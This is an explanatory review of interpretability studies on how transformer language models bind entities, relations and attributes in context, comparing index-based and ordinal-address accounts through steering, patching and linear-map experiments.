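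Some maps lack one or more cells. The map for personal relationships, for example, has no visible region for relation 1 of entity 3. Dai and colleagues suggest they may have sampled too few points, used too few dimensions or chosen unsuitable settings. When they measured the logits along the entity and relation directions, the curves for several attributes overlapped substantially. They concluded that two dimensions are not always enough to separate the cells. The steering experiments use five dimensions, so a cell missing from the map may still be distinct in those experiments.

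The researchers take the map as evidence that the model predicts attributes according to their cells, but much of the pattern could have a simpler explanation. When a sampled point coincides with an attribute's own position, the formula adds nothing and the logit stays at its normal level. The further away the point is, the larger the edit. If larger edits simply lower the logit more, the highest logit at any point on the map would belong to the attribute whose original position is nearest. The map would then divide into one region per cell, with boundaries about halfway between neighbours. This is called a Voronoi diagram, and the researchers describe their map as Voronoi-like.

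On this reading, the map still shows that attributes with the same indices lie close together and that moving them along these directions makes them harder to retrieve, but not that an attribute takes on the indices of the cell it enters. Testing that would require moving "Berlin" into cell (2, 1) and asking the model where Jose was born. If it answered "Berlin" instead of "Austin", that would show that an attribute's position in the subspace determines which question the model uses it to answer. The caption describes the boundaries as places where the predicted attribute switches, but the procedure in the text records only the logit of the attribute being edited.

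Dai and colleagues also leave the sign of α unexplained. They write that they gradually move each activation towards the sampled point, yet they give α as −0.4. With orthonormal rows, an α of 0.4 would move the activation 40% of the way to the point, and −0.4 moves it the same distance in the opposite direction. If an attribute is at (2, 2) and the sampled point is (1, 1), an α of −0.4 takes it to (2.4, 2.4). The negative sign may be a misprint or a different sign convention in the code. If the logit depends mainly on the size of the edit, the map would look much the same with either sign, because the edit is zero at the attribute's own position and grows with distance in both cases.

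### Disrupting the subspace

The perturbation test measures accuracy, the share of questions that the model answers correctly. Dai and colleagues edited the attributes in one of two ways:

perturbation in the subspace: edited activation = activation + α × Wᵀ × (W × activation)

random control: edited activation = activation + α × R × (W × activation)

Here R is the transpose of a random projection matrix. If the rows of W are orthonormal, the first edit multiplies the activation's position in the subspace by 1 + α and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. With α = 0.5, an attribute at (1, 2) moves to (1.5, 3). The control uses the same position to set the size of the edit but applies the edit along unrelated directions.

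In both models, accuracy fell sharply as α increased for the edit within the subspace but hardly changed for the random edit. Attribute retrieval is therefore much more sensitive to these directions than to random ones. This result is easier to interpret than a shift in logits because it concerns the models' answers.

Dai and colleagues do not describe the scale of the random matrix, so it is unclear how closely the control matches the main edit. If the matrix's rows are shorter than those of W, the control adds a smaller vector and should do less damage for that reason alone. In their plots of the activations after each edit, only the edit within the subspace visibly changed the distribution there. This confirms that the random edit did not change the indices, but it doesn't show that the two edits were equally large.

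A fall in accuracy is also less specific evidence than a change to a predicted answer, because many kinds of damage could make a model fail, including damage to the part of the activation that identifies the word itself. The wrong answers could help separate these possibilities. In the simplified two-dimensional case, an α of 1 doubles every position, so an attribute moves from cell (1, 1) to cell (2, 2). If the cells work as proposed, that attribute should start to appear as an answer to questions about cell (2, 2). The researchers report only accuracy, so it is unclear whether the errors follow this pattern.

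### Attention heads at the last token

To find components that use the indices, Dai and colleagues patched attention heads one at a time at the final "to". This requires a second prompt in which the last token should have different indices but the answer is the same. They made one by exchanging the cities in each man's sentence:

| | Original prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sean | Hails from Phoenix, resides in Perm | Hails from Perm, resides in Phoenix |
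| Jose | Born in Austin, lives in Berlin | Born in Berlin, lives in Austin |
| Question | Sean to Perm, Jose to | Sean to Perm, Jose to |
| Cell at the last token | (2, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Correct answer | Berlin | Berlin |

If a head carries the relation index, copying its output from the second prompt into the first should direct the model to cell (2, 1), which contains "Austin" in the original story, and lower the logit of "Berlin". A head that only carries the word "Berlin" should have a similar output in both runs, so patching it should change little. Because the answer is the same in both prompts, the comparison can isolate information about where to find it. But it doesn't separate the relation from the order of facts, since "Berlin" also moves from second to first place among the facts about Jose.

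The researchers calculated a score for each head:

patching score = (logit after patching − original logit) / original logit

If patching reduces the logit of "Berlin" from 12 to 9, the score is −0.25, so a head that redirects the model away from "Berlin" has a negative score. The researchers used 300 examples from each domain and found that a fairly small group of heads, mostly in the middle layers, had high scores. "High" presumably refers to the size of the change, although they do not state this explicitly.

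They then ablated the heads in order of score, replacing each head's output with its average. Accuracy fell sharply in both models, much more than when they ablated random heads. So these heads matter for answering one-shot queries, and patching suggests that at least some of them carry index information. Ablation does not show what each head does. Some may bring the indices to the last token and others may use them to retrieve the answer from the story, and removing either kind would reduce accuracy.

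Dai and colleagues list two open questions among the study's limitations: which components make up the full circuit that performs the task, and how the model assigns the indices. They also note that models may use surface cues or statistical regularities alongside the indices, and they did not measure how much each contributes.

*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* shows that a much smaller transformer can implement this kind of lookup. The paper examines the circuit of a model with two attention layers and no MLP layers, which learned to perform an artificial retrieval task perfectly. At each fact, the first layer writes the content to retrieve and an address, which is approximately the sum of an entity part and a relation part. The second layer compares the query with these addresses and retrieves the content where they match. Patching the address switched the model's prediction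 to a wrong candidate. The sum accounts for 99.8% of the variation in the addresses, so in this model the entity and the relation contribute almost independently, much as the two indices would in a regular grid. However, the model learned only this task, and a language model trained on ordinary text may arrive at a different solution.

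## Does the index stand for the relation or for the fact's place in the text?

Shifting the relation index moves a model's scores towards the attribute of another relation, but this doesn't show what the shifted coordinate represents. When a text gives its facts in a fixed order, the relation's meaning, its index, the fact's place in the text and the token's position all change together, so a coordinate that tracks one will seem to track the others.

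Suppose a text says the table was made in Australia and designed in Japan, then says the brush was designed in France and made in China. A model asked where the brush was designed could find "France" in at least four ways:

| Reading | What leads the model to "France" |
|---|---|
| Two indices | Entity index 2 and relation index 2 |
| One address per fact | Third place in the order of mention |
| Meaning | The brush and the idea of designing |
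| Token position | The position of "France" in the sequence of tokens |

Dai and colleagues argue for two indices, and Zhou argues for one address per fact. They rely on different experiments, and the most informative ones use texts that break the usual order.

### Reordered and missing facts

Dai and colleagues altered their stories in two ways to test whether the relation index only reflects surface order. The shuffled version changes the order of the second and third entities' attributes, and the ablated version removes some of them. Both versions leave the first entity's facts unchanged, so every relation keeps its index.

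They then fitted a projection to one version of the texts and used it to predict the indices in another. Projections fitted to shuffled or ablated texts predicted the indices in the original texts with an R² of around 0.8, and projections fitted to the original texts did similarly well on the altered ones. The plotted activations also still formed a rough grid, although individual points moved.

An R² of 0.8 is higher than a fact's place in the text could explain. Suppose a projection detects only a fact's place in its own entity's list, and the shuffled texts swap the first and third facts of the second and third entities. The projection is wrong by two for four of the twelve attributes, so its R² for the relation index is about −0.07. Even if it predicts the entity index perfectly, its average R² for the two indices is about 0.47.

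The same calculation applies if the model gives each of the twelve facts a separate address. In regular texts, a linear projection could assign each address the correct pair of indices, so a good fit there does not rule this out. In shuffled texts, however, the projection would still assign (2, 1) to the fifth fact, whatever relation it expressed. The activations of the attributes therefore seem to contain information about the relation. The fall from a nearly perfect fit to 0.8 suggests that place may have some influence too.

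Dai and colleagues also steered the relation index at the last token in these altered texts, and the logits of both models shifted as they had in the unaltered stories.

Neither the shuffling test nor the ablation test shows whether the coordinate encodes a relation's index or its meaning, because the first entity still introduces the relations in the usual order. A coordinate that encoded the meaning "birthplace" would hold up equally well in both tests.

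### Relations with similar meanings

In another experiment, Dai and colleagues looked for information about meaning in the subspace. They wrote texts that give each person four relations, some of them near-synonyms. In one text, Bob works as a coach and serves as an editor, but he hates being a guard and dislikes being a student. These relations form two similar pairs. In other texts, three of the relations are similar, and the different one comes first or last.

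The researchers projected the attributes into the subspace with the matrix they had fitted to the main stories and computed the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Attributes of similar relations formed blocks of high similarity, and the blocks changed with the pattern of meanings. The pattern was much less clear with a random projection. Dai and colleagues conclude that relations with similar meanings receive similar representations, and therefore similar indices.

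This behavior doesn't fit a pure index. Four relations introduced one after another would have indices 1, 2, 3 and 4 whatever they mean, so the similarities would be the same in every pattern. The results could still fit an index if the model treats near-synonyms as one type of relation. "Works as" and "serves as" would then share index 1, and "hates" and "dislikes" would share index 2. The model would still be numbering relations, but it would have to use their meanings to decide which ones are the same type.

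A simpler explanation is that the coordinate partly represents meaning. In the main job stories, the current job always comes first and the disliked job last. A projection fitted to those stories could learn to output 1 for current work and 4 for dislike. Applied to Bob, it would place "coach" and "editor" near 1 and "guard" and "student" near 4, which would produce the observed blocks without any index.

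In stories that begin with the disliked job, that job should move to 1 if the coordinate is an index and stay near 4 if the coordinate represents meaning. None of the controlled tests varies the order in which the relations appear for the first entity, so the question remains open for the attribute tokens.

### One address for each fact

Zhou examined the question instead of the attributes. The prompts list simple facts, such as "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth", and then ask what one person eats. Zhou computed the ordinal vectors from the activation of the prompt's last token, which is the model's state just before it answers:

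ordinal vector from fact p to fact q = average of (state for the question about q − state for the question about p)

The average runs over many lists with different names and foods. To explain why such a vector might work in a new list, Zhou proposes the ordinal addressing hypothesis:

state after the question = context offset + fact address + small error

The context offset is what a particular text contributes to the model's state for every question about that text. The fact address depends only on the order in which facts are mentioned, so the second fact has the same address in every text. Later layers then retrieve the fact at that address in the current text. If the hypothesis is right, subtracting one state from another for the same text cancels the offset and leaves the difference between their fact addresses.

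Zhou first checked this in lists of two facts. The change in the model's state from one question to the other pointed in almost the same direction in lists with new names, with average cosines of 0.93 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 0.88 in Gemma-3-4B-IT and 0.92 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Zhou then reversed the two facts and asked the same pair of questions. The change pointed almost the opposite way, with cosines of −0.93, −0.82 and −0.85 for the three models in the same order. If the state mainly recorded which person the question named, reversing the facts would have made little difference.

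The transfer test used four facts because, with only two, any edit that disturbs the original answer might produce the other one. Zhou added each ordinal vector once, at one layer, while the model processed a question about a new list. An edit succeeded only if the model gave the complete intended answer. The table shows the results for 12,288 cases per model.

| Edit to the state | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
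|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal vector | 84.1% | 53.9% | 36.2% |
| Random vector of equal length | At most 0.01% | At most 0.01% | At most 0.01% |
| Ceiling | 96.9% | 96.4% | 91.9% |

In Qwen, the ordinal vector's effect comes fairly close to the ceiling, which Zhou measured by using the model's own state for the target question. In Llama, the effect is well under half of the ceiling, so a shared address explains only part of the effect of using the model's own state there.

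The vectors depend on the model having read the facts. When Zhou computed them from the questions alone and scaled them to a common length, they never produced the intended answer. Vectors computed from a prompt that listed only the names produced it in at most 3.9% of cases.

Zhou also replaced the entire state with one from a different list, where the question was about a fact at another place. Qwen then answered with the fact at that place in its own list in 80.9% of cases, Gemma in 72.0% and Llama in 51.3%. The copied state evidently encoded a place in the list rather than a particular food.

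The ordinal vectors also worked on short paragraphs with varied verbs and unrelated sentences between the facts, though less often (44.5%, 42.4% and 14.0%). Even in plain lists, addresses are shared only approximately. The average state for each position in the order of mention explained 66% of the variation between questions in Qwen, 29% in Gemma and 49% in Llama. The average state for each person explained none of it.

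Models appear to acquire this organisation during training. In OLMo-2-7B, which has public training checkpoints, reversing the facts did not reverse the change between questions after 5 billion training tokens (cosine 0.98), but it did by 42 billion tokens (cosine −0.61).

### Names, tokens and long lists

In most of these lists, each fact has one person, so the third name belongs to the third fact. To separate the order of names from the order of facts, Zhou used lists such as "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear." Carol is the third name but appears in the second fact.

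The states for such questions were closer to the average for the fact's position than to the average for the name's position in 99.2% of cases in Qwen and 96.2% in both Gemma and Llama. Vectors chosen by the order of facts produced the intended answer in 65.3% of cases in Qwen, 34.0% in Gemma and 12.1% in Llama. Vectors chosen by the order of names never produced their intended answer.

This is a problem for an entity index that counts every individual, because Carol would have index 3. It is less of a problem if the model treats "Alice and Bob" as a single entity. Dai and colleagues did not test joint subjects, so their results don't show how the entity index counts them.

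In Zhou's tests, order of mention predicted the model's answers better than token position did. Zhou lengthened some facts and inserted filler between others, so that the fact at a given place in the list was no longer the usual number of tokens from the question. When order and distance predicted different answers, the ordinal vector more often produced the one that order predicted. The share of answers that followed order exceeded the share that followed distance by 72.1 percentage points in Qwen, 58.9 in Gemma and 28.4 in Llama. Another distance prediction, based on the shift from the starting fact, also did much worse than order in all three models.

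The addresses are less distinct in longer lists. Zhou measured the distance between each pair of neighbouring addresses and found that later addresses are closer together. In lists of eight, the distance between the last two addresses was 0.44 times the distance between the first two in Qwen, 0.13 times in Gemma and 0.25 times in Llama.

Steering also became less reliable. Success in Qwen fell from 75.6% with four facts to 50.4% with six and 33.7% with eight, while the ceiling stayed high. The first fact remained the easiest to reach, with success rates between 82% and 95%. Across models and list lengths, the distance from an address to its nearest neighbour predicted much of the variation in success (R² of 0.82).

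Crowding matters for the comparison with the relation index because the stories of Dai and colleagues contain twelve facts. A model that used one address per fact would have to distinguish twelve addresses, while a model that used two indices would have to distinguish only three entities and four relations.

### Two people and two relations

Most of Zhou's lists cannot be used to detect a relation index, because every fact in a list has the same relation. Any relation component in the state would be identical for both questions and would cancel in the subtraction. Zhou found that a vector calibrated on "eats", once scaled to the right length, works nearly as well for owning an animal or playing an instrument as each relation's own vector. This shows that different relations share the ordinal vector, but the state could still contain information about the relation.

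The more informative lists have two people and two relations:

1. Alice eats the apple.
2. Alice carries the pear.
3. Bob eats the plum.
4. Bob carries the peach.

Zhou calibrated vectors on lists in this order and applied them to lists in two new orders. In one of these, the facts are "Alice eats", "Bob carries", "Alice carries" and "Bob eats". Suppose the question is what Alice eats, and the goal is to make the model answer with what she carries. This requires moving from the first fact to the second in the original order, but from the first to the third in the new one. If the index stands for the fact's place in the text, the old vector should therefore lead to what Bob carries.

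In both new orders, the text still introduces "eats" before "carries", so the two relations keep their indices. The old vector should therefore still work if it shifts a relation index, but if it shifts a fact address, only a vector chosen for the new places should work.

Zhou compared these vectors with a recalibrated one derived from other lists in the new order. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the intended one.

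| Model and change | Old vector | Vector for the new places | Recalibrated vector | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, relation | 22.6 | 61.6 | 68.5 | 77.3 |
| Qwen, person | 9.0 | 69.7 | 80.9 | 90.2 |
| Gemma, relation | 5.5 | 19.9 | 41.5 | 73.6 |
| Gemma, person | 17.6 | 40.8 | 61.1 | 79.2 |
| Llama, relation | 0.7 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 11.8 |
| Llama, person | 6.2 | 15.7 | 16.4 | 29.8 |

The Qwen results clearly favour fact addresses. The old relation vector still has some effect, raising the share of these relation cases in which Qwen gives the intended answer by roughly 16 points, from 6.4% without any edit. A weak relation component could explain this, but so could overlap between ordinal vectors. For example, moving from the first fact to the second and from the first to the third may involve partly the same direction.

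Gemma's results are harder to interpret. Choosing the vector by the facts' new places in the text raises success for relation changes from 5.5% to 19.9%, but recalibrating the vector doubles that rate. The recalibrated vector includes anything that separates the two questions in the new order, so the shared addresses leave out much of what affects Gemma's answers.

In Llama, even substituting in the model's own state for the target question produces the intended answer in only 11.8% of relation changes. A steering vector's failure therefore provides little evidence about how the model represents relations. The rate may be low because later layers still use the original relation from the question's other tokens, which Zhou left unchanged. This limits the comparison with Dai and colleagues, who reported a relation index in a closely related model, Llama3-8B-Instruct.

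#### Changing the person and the relation together

Zhou also tested whether person and relation changes are additive. If the model uses independent indices for person and relation, the change from "Alice eats" to "Bob carries" should equal the person change plus the relation change, which usually should not be the case if it uses fact addresses.

Zhou's numerical example shows why. Suppose each address is a single number, and the four facts in their original order have addresses 0, 1, 2 and 4. Starting from "Alice eats" at 0:

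- The relation change leads to "Alice carries" and adds 1.
- The person change leads to "Bob eats" and adds 2.
- The sum of the two changes is 3, but "Bob carries" is at 4.

If the last two facts swap places, "Bob carries" is at 2 and "Bob eats" is at 4. The relation change still adds 1, but the person change now adds 4. Their sum is 5, while the joint change is 2. The people and relations are the same, but the sum has gone from 1 too low to 3 too high. Uneven spacing and the order of the facts are enough to produce the error.

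In Qwen, the joint vector gave the intended answer in 68.5% of cases, compared with 43.8% for the sum. The rates were 57.1% and 44.0% in Gemma, and 26.0% and 18.8% in Llama. The sum was longer than the joint vector, but scaling it down lowered its success rate, so its length does not explain the difference.

An irregular grid of entity-relation cells could also produce a failure to add up. Zhou therefore used the fact addresses to predict the direction of the discrepancy in lists with many different orders. The average cosine between the predicted and actual discrepancies was 0.47 in Qwen, 0.38 in Gemma and 0.46 in Llama, compared with −0.02 after shuffling the order labels. Fact addresses predict part of the discrepancy, but much of it remains unexplained.

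The geometry is also consistent with two indices, one for the person and one for the relation. The person and relation changes were nearly at right angles, and their sum pointed in much the same direction as the joint change, with cosines between 0.86 and 0.89. So the state may contain separate information about the person and the relation as well as a fact address. Some of this information could be a trace of the words in the question, which may not help the model find the answer.

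Other prompts show that the state reflects more than order of mention. After a list such as "Alice loves Bob. Carol loves David.", the question can be whom Alice loves or who loves Bob. Both concern the same fact, but a different part is missing in each. Zhou found that the state reflects both the fact and the missing part, and that the two contributions are nearly additive. Vectors that changed only the missing part worked in 52% of cases in Qwen, 65% in Gemma and 34% in Llama. However, this second contribution identifies a role within a fact rather than a type of relation.

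### Why the two accounts can both be partly right

The two studies do not contradict each other outright, because they edit different tokens in different prompts:

| | Dai and colleagues | Zhou |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Stories with three entities and four relations | Mostly lists of four facts with one relation |
| Question | An example implies the relation | The question names the relation |
| Edited tokens | Attributes, entities and the last token | The last token |
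| Main models | Llama3-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B |
| Measure of steering | Logits of two answers | Share of complete intended answers |

Zhou tested Qwen3-8B on lists with a single relation, where the ordinal vector succeeded in 34.6% of cases against a ceiling of 74.8%. The large gap could reflect other information in the state, but Zhou did not design the lists to detect a relation index.

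The question format may also matter. The direct question "What does Bob carry?" names the relation, so the model can identify the fact earlier than with the one-shot query "Sean to Perm, Jose to". The last token might then contain a fact address for the direct question and a relation index for the one-shot query. Running Zhou's rearranged lists with Dai and colleagues' questions would help settle this.

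### Position, names and direct pointers

Models may also combine several ways of finding a fact. *Mixing Mechanisms* describes three. Positional retrieval uses where the relevant group of words appears in the text, lexical retrieval uses the word in the question, and reflexive retrieval uses a pointer to the answer's own token.

To separate them, the researchers ran a model on pairs of prompts designed to make each mechanism predict a different answer. In one pair, the original prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and then asks about Tim. The other prompt says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and then asks about Ann. The researchers copied the last token's activation from the second prompt into the original one:

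- Positional retrieval predicts "jam", because Ann's fact was second in the other prompt and Joe's fact is second here.
- Lexical retrieval predicts "ale", which Ann loves in the original prompt.
- Reflexive retrieval predicts "pie", the answer in the other prompt, which also appears in this one.

If the copied activation had no effect, the answer would remain "tea". An answer of "pie" needs a further check, because the copied activation might already contain the word itself. The researchers therefore tested an answer that did not occur in the original prompt, such as "cod". Patching did not make the model answer "cod" at the chosen layer, but it did one layer later. The activation at the earlier layer thus seems to contain a pointer, which fails when its target is missing.

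With 20 groups of words in the prompt, positional retrieval accounted for only about 20% of Gemma-2-2b-it's answers for groups in the middle of the list. Many of the unexplained answers were close to the predicted position, so the positional signal was present but imprecise. Zhou found that later addresses lie closer together, which could explain this imprecision geometrically.

The researchers then built a formula that combines the three mechanisms to predict the probability of each candidate answer. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.95. A formula based only on the exact position scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every candidate the same probability (0.50). This comparison exaggerates the weakness of position, because a position-only formula that let the signal spread to neighbouring groups scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which word the question asked for.

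As the researchers added more filler text, the lexical effect declined and the positional signal became more diffuse. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional information for the first half of the list had almost vanished, except for the first group.

These experiments don't test the relation index, because they don't include entities with several relations of the same kind. But they make it less likely that any one coordinate explains retrieval in every text. A model that can use the name "Ann" directly might also use a relation such as "designed in" directly when the question contains it.

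### Lookups that follow one another

A model might also use two indices at one stage and a single address at a later one. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes such a sequence in models answering questions about what characters believe. In a typical story, two people at a restaurant each fill a different container with a different drink, and the model must say what one of them believes a container holds.

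The researchers call the basic operation a lookback. The model copies the same reference information to two places. One copy, the address, is stored at an earlier token alongside some useful information, called the payload. The other copy, the pointer, moves to a later token. An attention head matches the pointer with the address and retrieves the payload.

In these stories, the model performs two lookbacks in succession:

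1. The ordering IDs of the character and the container act as a pointer. They lead to the drink's token, where the model retrieves the drink's ordering ID.
2. The drink's ordering ID then acts as a pointer to the same token, where the model retrieves the drink itself.

Prakash and colleagues tested the second lookup in Llama-3-70B-Instruct by patching the last token's activation from another story into the original one. The original story mentioned beer and then coffee, and the correct answer was "coffee". The other story used different drinks, and its answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. Patching layers 34 to 52 made the model answer "beer", which was the first drink in the original story but the answer to neither question. The patched activation must therefore have carried the drink's place, which the model then looked up in the original story. Patching after layer 56 instead produced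 "tea", so by then the activation contained the drink itself. The effects were consistent across 80 cases.

Tests at other tokens support the earlier lookup. In layers 33 to 38, swapping the information at the two drinks' tokens made the model give the other drink. The ordering IDs of the characters and containers had their effect in layers 20 to 34, provided the researchers held the activations at the drinks' tokens fixed. Prakash and colleagues found similar mechanisms in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct.

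They also found a lookback in stories with a sentence stating whether one character can observe the other. Changing that sentence's representation could change the answer from "unknown" to the drink the character would have seen. In the middle layers, this worked only when they patched both the sentence and the later tokens that refer back to it, as expected if a pointer and an address have to match.

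This sequence suggests how Dai and colleagues' account might fit with Zhou's. An edit before the first lookup would change a pair of indices, while an edit after it would change the place of a single item. Zhou's results across layers are compatible with such a sequence. Within a fixed set of names, the state first reflects the person in the question, then the fact address and finally the requested content. In Gemma, the ordinal vector's success falls from 44.3% at one layer to zero at the next, although the model's own target state still works.

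The belief stories do not establish that the pair consists of an entity index and a relation index. Each character fills only one container, so the character, the container and the drink always have the same place in the order. A container is also an object, not a relation. Stories in which both characters fill several containers in different orders would show whether the model can change one ordering ID while keeping the other.

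## Changing the relation in facts the model learned in training

A model that has learned in training to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" can also name the country's language or currency when asked. For facts learned in training, the equivalent of relation-index steering would be an edit that makes the model answer "French" or "the euro" to the same prompt about the capital.

Shifting a relation index can't change which relation the model recalls from training. "The capital of France is" and "The currency of France is" each introduce a single relation, which has index 1, so the index can't determine which attribute the model recalls. Raising it to 2 wouldn't help, because the prompt states no second fact about France. Longer prompts have the same problem, because a relation's index can differ from text to text. The weights were fixed in training, so whatever selects a currency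 from them has to work the same way in every text.

For facts learned in training, a representation of the relation would therefore need to encode the relation's meaning. It would have to be much the same for France and Japan, differ between "capital of" and "currency of", and take a form that later layers can combine with the entity. It would also have to distinguish relations with the same kind of answer, such as "mother of" and "father of". Researchers have looked for such a representation in how a model transforms an entity's activation, in the last token's activation, and in individual neurons and attention heads.

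### Relations as linear maps

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a simple formula can replace the model's computation from entity to attribute:

attribute ≈ W × entity + b

Here "entity" is the intermediate-layer activation at the last token of the entity's name, and "attribute" is the last-layer activation from which the model predicts the next token. Each relation has its own matrix W and vector b. The same activation for "France" could give "Paris" with the W and b for capitals, and "euro" with those for currencies.

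Hernandez and colleagues derived W from the model instead of learning W through training. For a given prompt, they computed the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. In one dimension, the Jacobian is the slope of a curve. If an input of 3 gives an output of 10 and the slope there is 2, then W is 2 and b is 10 − 2 × 3 = 4, so the formula predicts an output of 11 for an input of 3.5. The prediction is accurate only if the curve is nearly straight between the two inputs. They averaged W and b over eight examples of each relation and multiplied the averaged W by a constant greater than 1, because the averages underestimated how much the output changes.

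They tested 47 relations, mainly in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, and measured how often the formula's top prediction matched the model's own. It matched for most entities in 48% of the relations. For company CEOs, no linear method they tried exceeded 6%, although GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies. A version without W, which adds the same vector to every entity, performed worse, so getting from a country to its capital takes more than adding a constant vector.

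Hernandez and colleagues also used the maps to change answers. GPT-J completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", and the same sentence about Cat Stevens with "guitar". Running the formula backwards gives the change that should turn one answer into the other:

change to the entity's activation = inverse of W × (activation for "guitar" − activation for "trumpet")

In practice, the edits used an approximate inverse of W that keeps only its strongest directions. An edit succeeded if "guitar" became the model's top prediction. For almost all relations, edits succeeded more often than the formula matched the model's predictions.

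However, this edit changes the musician's instrument but not the relation. W and b describe how the model processes an entity once the prompt has named a relation. The method doesn't identify an activation containing the relation itself that a researcher could shift from "plays the instrument" to "was born in".

### Do the maps encode relations?

In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tested whether a map that works for one relation encodes something broader than that relation. They applied each relation's map to the entities of every other relation.

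Many maps worked well outside their own relation, especially when the two relations concerned the same property. Three relations concern the gender that a model associates with a characteristic, a university degree or an occupation. Their maps were interchangeable, with accuracies of around 0.65, and the occupation map did better on characteristics than the characteristics map did. Maps for relations whose answer is a country were also interchangeable. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract coarse properties, such as "country of", rather than encoding distinct relations.

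The gender result is weaker than it looks because these relations have few possible answers, so a map that always gave the most common one could score fairly well. Christ and colleagues also trained their maps to produce the correct attribute, while Hernandez and colleagues derived theirs from the model's own computation. A trained map can pick up a property contained in the entity's activation even if the model answers the question some other way.

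The maps can be compressed, which is further evidence that they share structure. The 47 separate maps for GPT-J contain about 788 million numbers. Christ and colleagues trained small networks to generate all the maps from shared parts, and networks with fewer than a million parameters reproduced the attributes better than the separate maps did. Part of this advantage came from memorisation. In a larger collection of 79 relations, mean accuracy on facts outside the training set was 0.42, compared with 0.30 for always guessing the most common answer. The networks could also produce maps for new relations, but only if the training set contained a very similar one. Arithmetic relations such as "number plus 6" were an exception, with an accuracy of 0.96 on new relations.

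A linear map for "country of" couldn't distinguish "manufactured in" from "designed in", which the relation index has to do. If linear maps capture only coarse properties, they describe a different kind of representation from the one Dai and colleagues steered.

In an October 2026 follow-up, *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues traced the success of the maps to the entity. They repeated the original test in OLMo-3-7B. The map for a country's capital matched the model's answer 87.5% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the map for a person's father. The researchers then tried to predict such differences without using the relation.

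Their tool, the "entity lens", also uses averaged Jacobians, but computes them on the prompt "{} is known for", filled with entities of one type. Applied to France, it ranks the words the model tends to produce about France without being asked for a particular fact. Across 28 relations, how highly the lens ranked the model's answers had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the success of the linear maps. Controlling for how common the answer is and how many entities share it raised the correlation to 0.78.

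So a linear map seems to work when the attribute is already prominent in the entity's activation. In a separate check, the model wrote freely about each entity. It mentioned a city's country in 96% of cases and a person's father in 11%, which fits this explanation.

The explanation doesn't cover every relation. The map for the gender of a name did 29 percentage points better than the lens predicted, perhaps because there are only two possible answers. The university map also did better than predicted, but for 54 of 91 people the model's answer began with the word "University", and a map can get that token right without identifying the university. Rohweder and colleagues also chose each map's settings using the same entities they scored it on, so the success rates may be too high.

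### Function vectors

Other work looks for the relation in a vector that researchers can move between prompts. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) started with prompts that show a task through examples, such as a list of countries and their capitals that ends with a country whose capital is missing. They found that a small number of attention heads carry a compact representation of the task, which they call a function vector.

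The intervention has the same form as steering. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) describes extracting the vector from a prompt with several examples and adding it to the residual stream while the model processes a prompt without examples. The model then tends to perform the task. A vector for capitals should therefore make the model answer "Spain" with "Madrid", even though the new prompt doesn't mention capitals.

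Todd and colleagues reported that adding the vectors in middle layers had strong effects across tasks and models, including in ordinary text that did not resemble the original lists. Adding two vectors together also made the model perform a more complex task, to some extent.

The examples in these prompts imply a relation without naming it, as "Sean to Perm" does in the one-shot queries of Dai and colleagues. But "Sean to Perm" is informative only together with the story, while a function vector for capitals works without any story, so it has to specify the task itself.

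Todd and colleagues found that function vectors often contain information about the set of possible outputs, but that this information alone was not enough to reconstruct a working vector. Function vectors therefore seem to encode more than the kind of answer, such as a city, and more than the broad properties that Christ and colleagues found in linear maps.

### Moving a relation from one question to another

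The experiment closest to relation-index steering replaces the relation in one question with the relation from another. In *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, Wang, Whyte and Xu (2024) used questions of the form "Given banana, the color of this food is". They first measured which activations at the last token affect the answer through the relation and which through the entity. In Mistral-7b-instruct, activations in layers 4 to 15 affected the answer only through the relation, and those from layer 16 onwards affected it through both.

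If the earlier layers contain the relation without the entity, their activations should work in a question about something else. Wang and colleagues tested this as follows:

1. They ran "Given milk, the color of this food is" and saved the activations of the last token.
2. They ran a question such as "Given banana, the height of this food is".
3. They replaced the last token's activations in the banana question with the saved ones, from the first layer up to a chosen layer.

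The model should answer "yellow" if only the relation moves, and "white" if information about milk moves with it. The table shows how often each kind of answer occurred for four of the ten relations.

| Relation moved | Intended answer, replacing up to layers 9–17 | Other question's answer, same layers | Intended answer, replacing up to layers 18–32 | Other question's answer, same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
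| Capital of a country | 88.3% | 3.5% | 3.3% | 94.1% |
| Language of a country | 85.5% | 4.1% | 2.6% | 97.5% |
| Currency of a country | 91.3% | 4.1% | 6.3% | 95.3% |
| Color of a food | 84.7% | 5.9% | 2.4% | 93.3% |

The last two rates for currencies add up to more than 100%, perhaps because some countries' currencies share a name. For all ten relations, the model gave the intended answer in 82% to 91% of cases when the replacement ended in layers 9 to 17, but in less than 9% when it ended in layers 5 to 8. The abrupt change after layer 17 suggests that by then the last token carries information about the original entity or even the answer.

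Wang and colleagues also inserted the saved activations into prompts that named only an entity, such as "Given France,". For most relations, the model gave the right attribute about as often as it did with the full question. Star constellations and company CEOs were exceptions.

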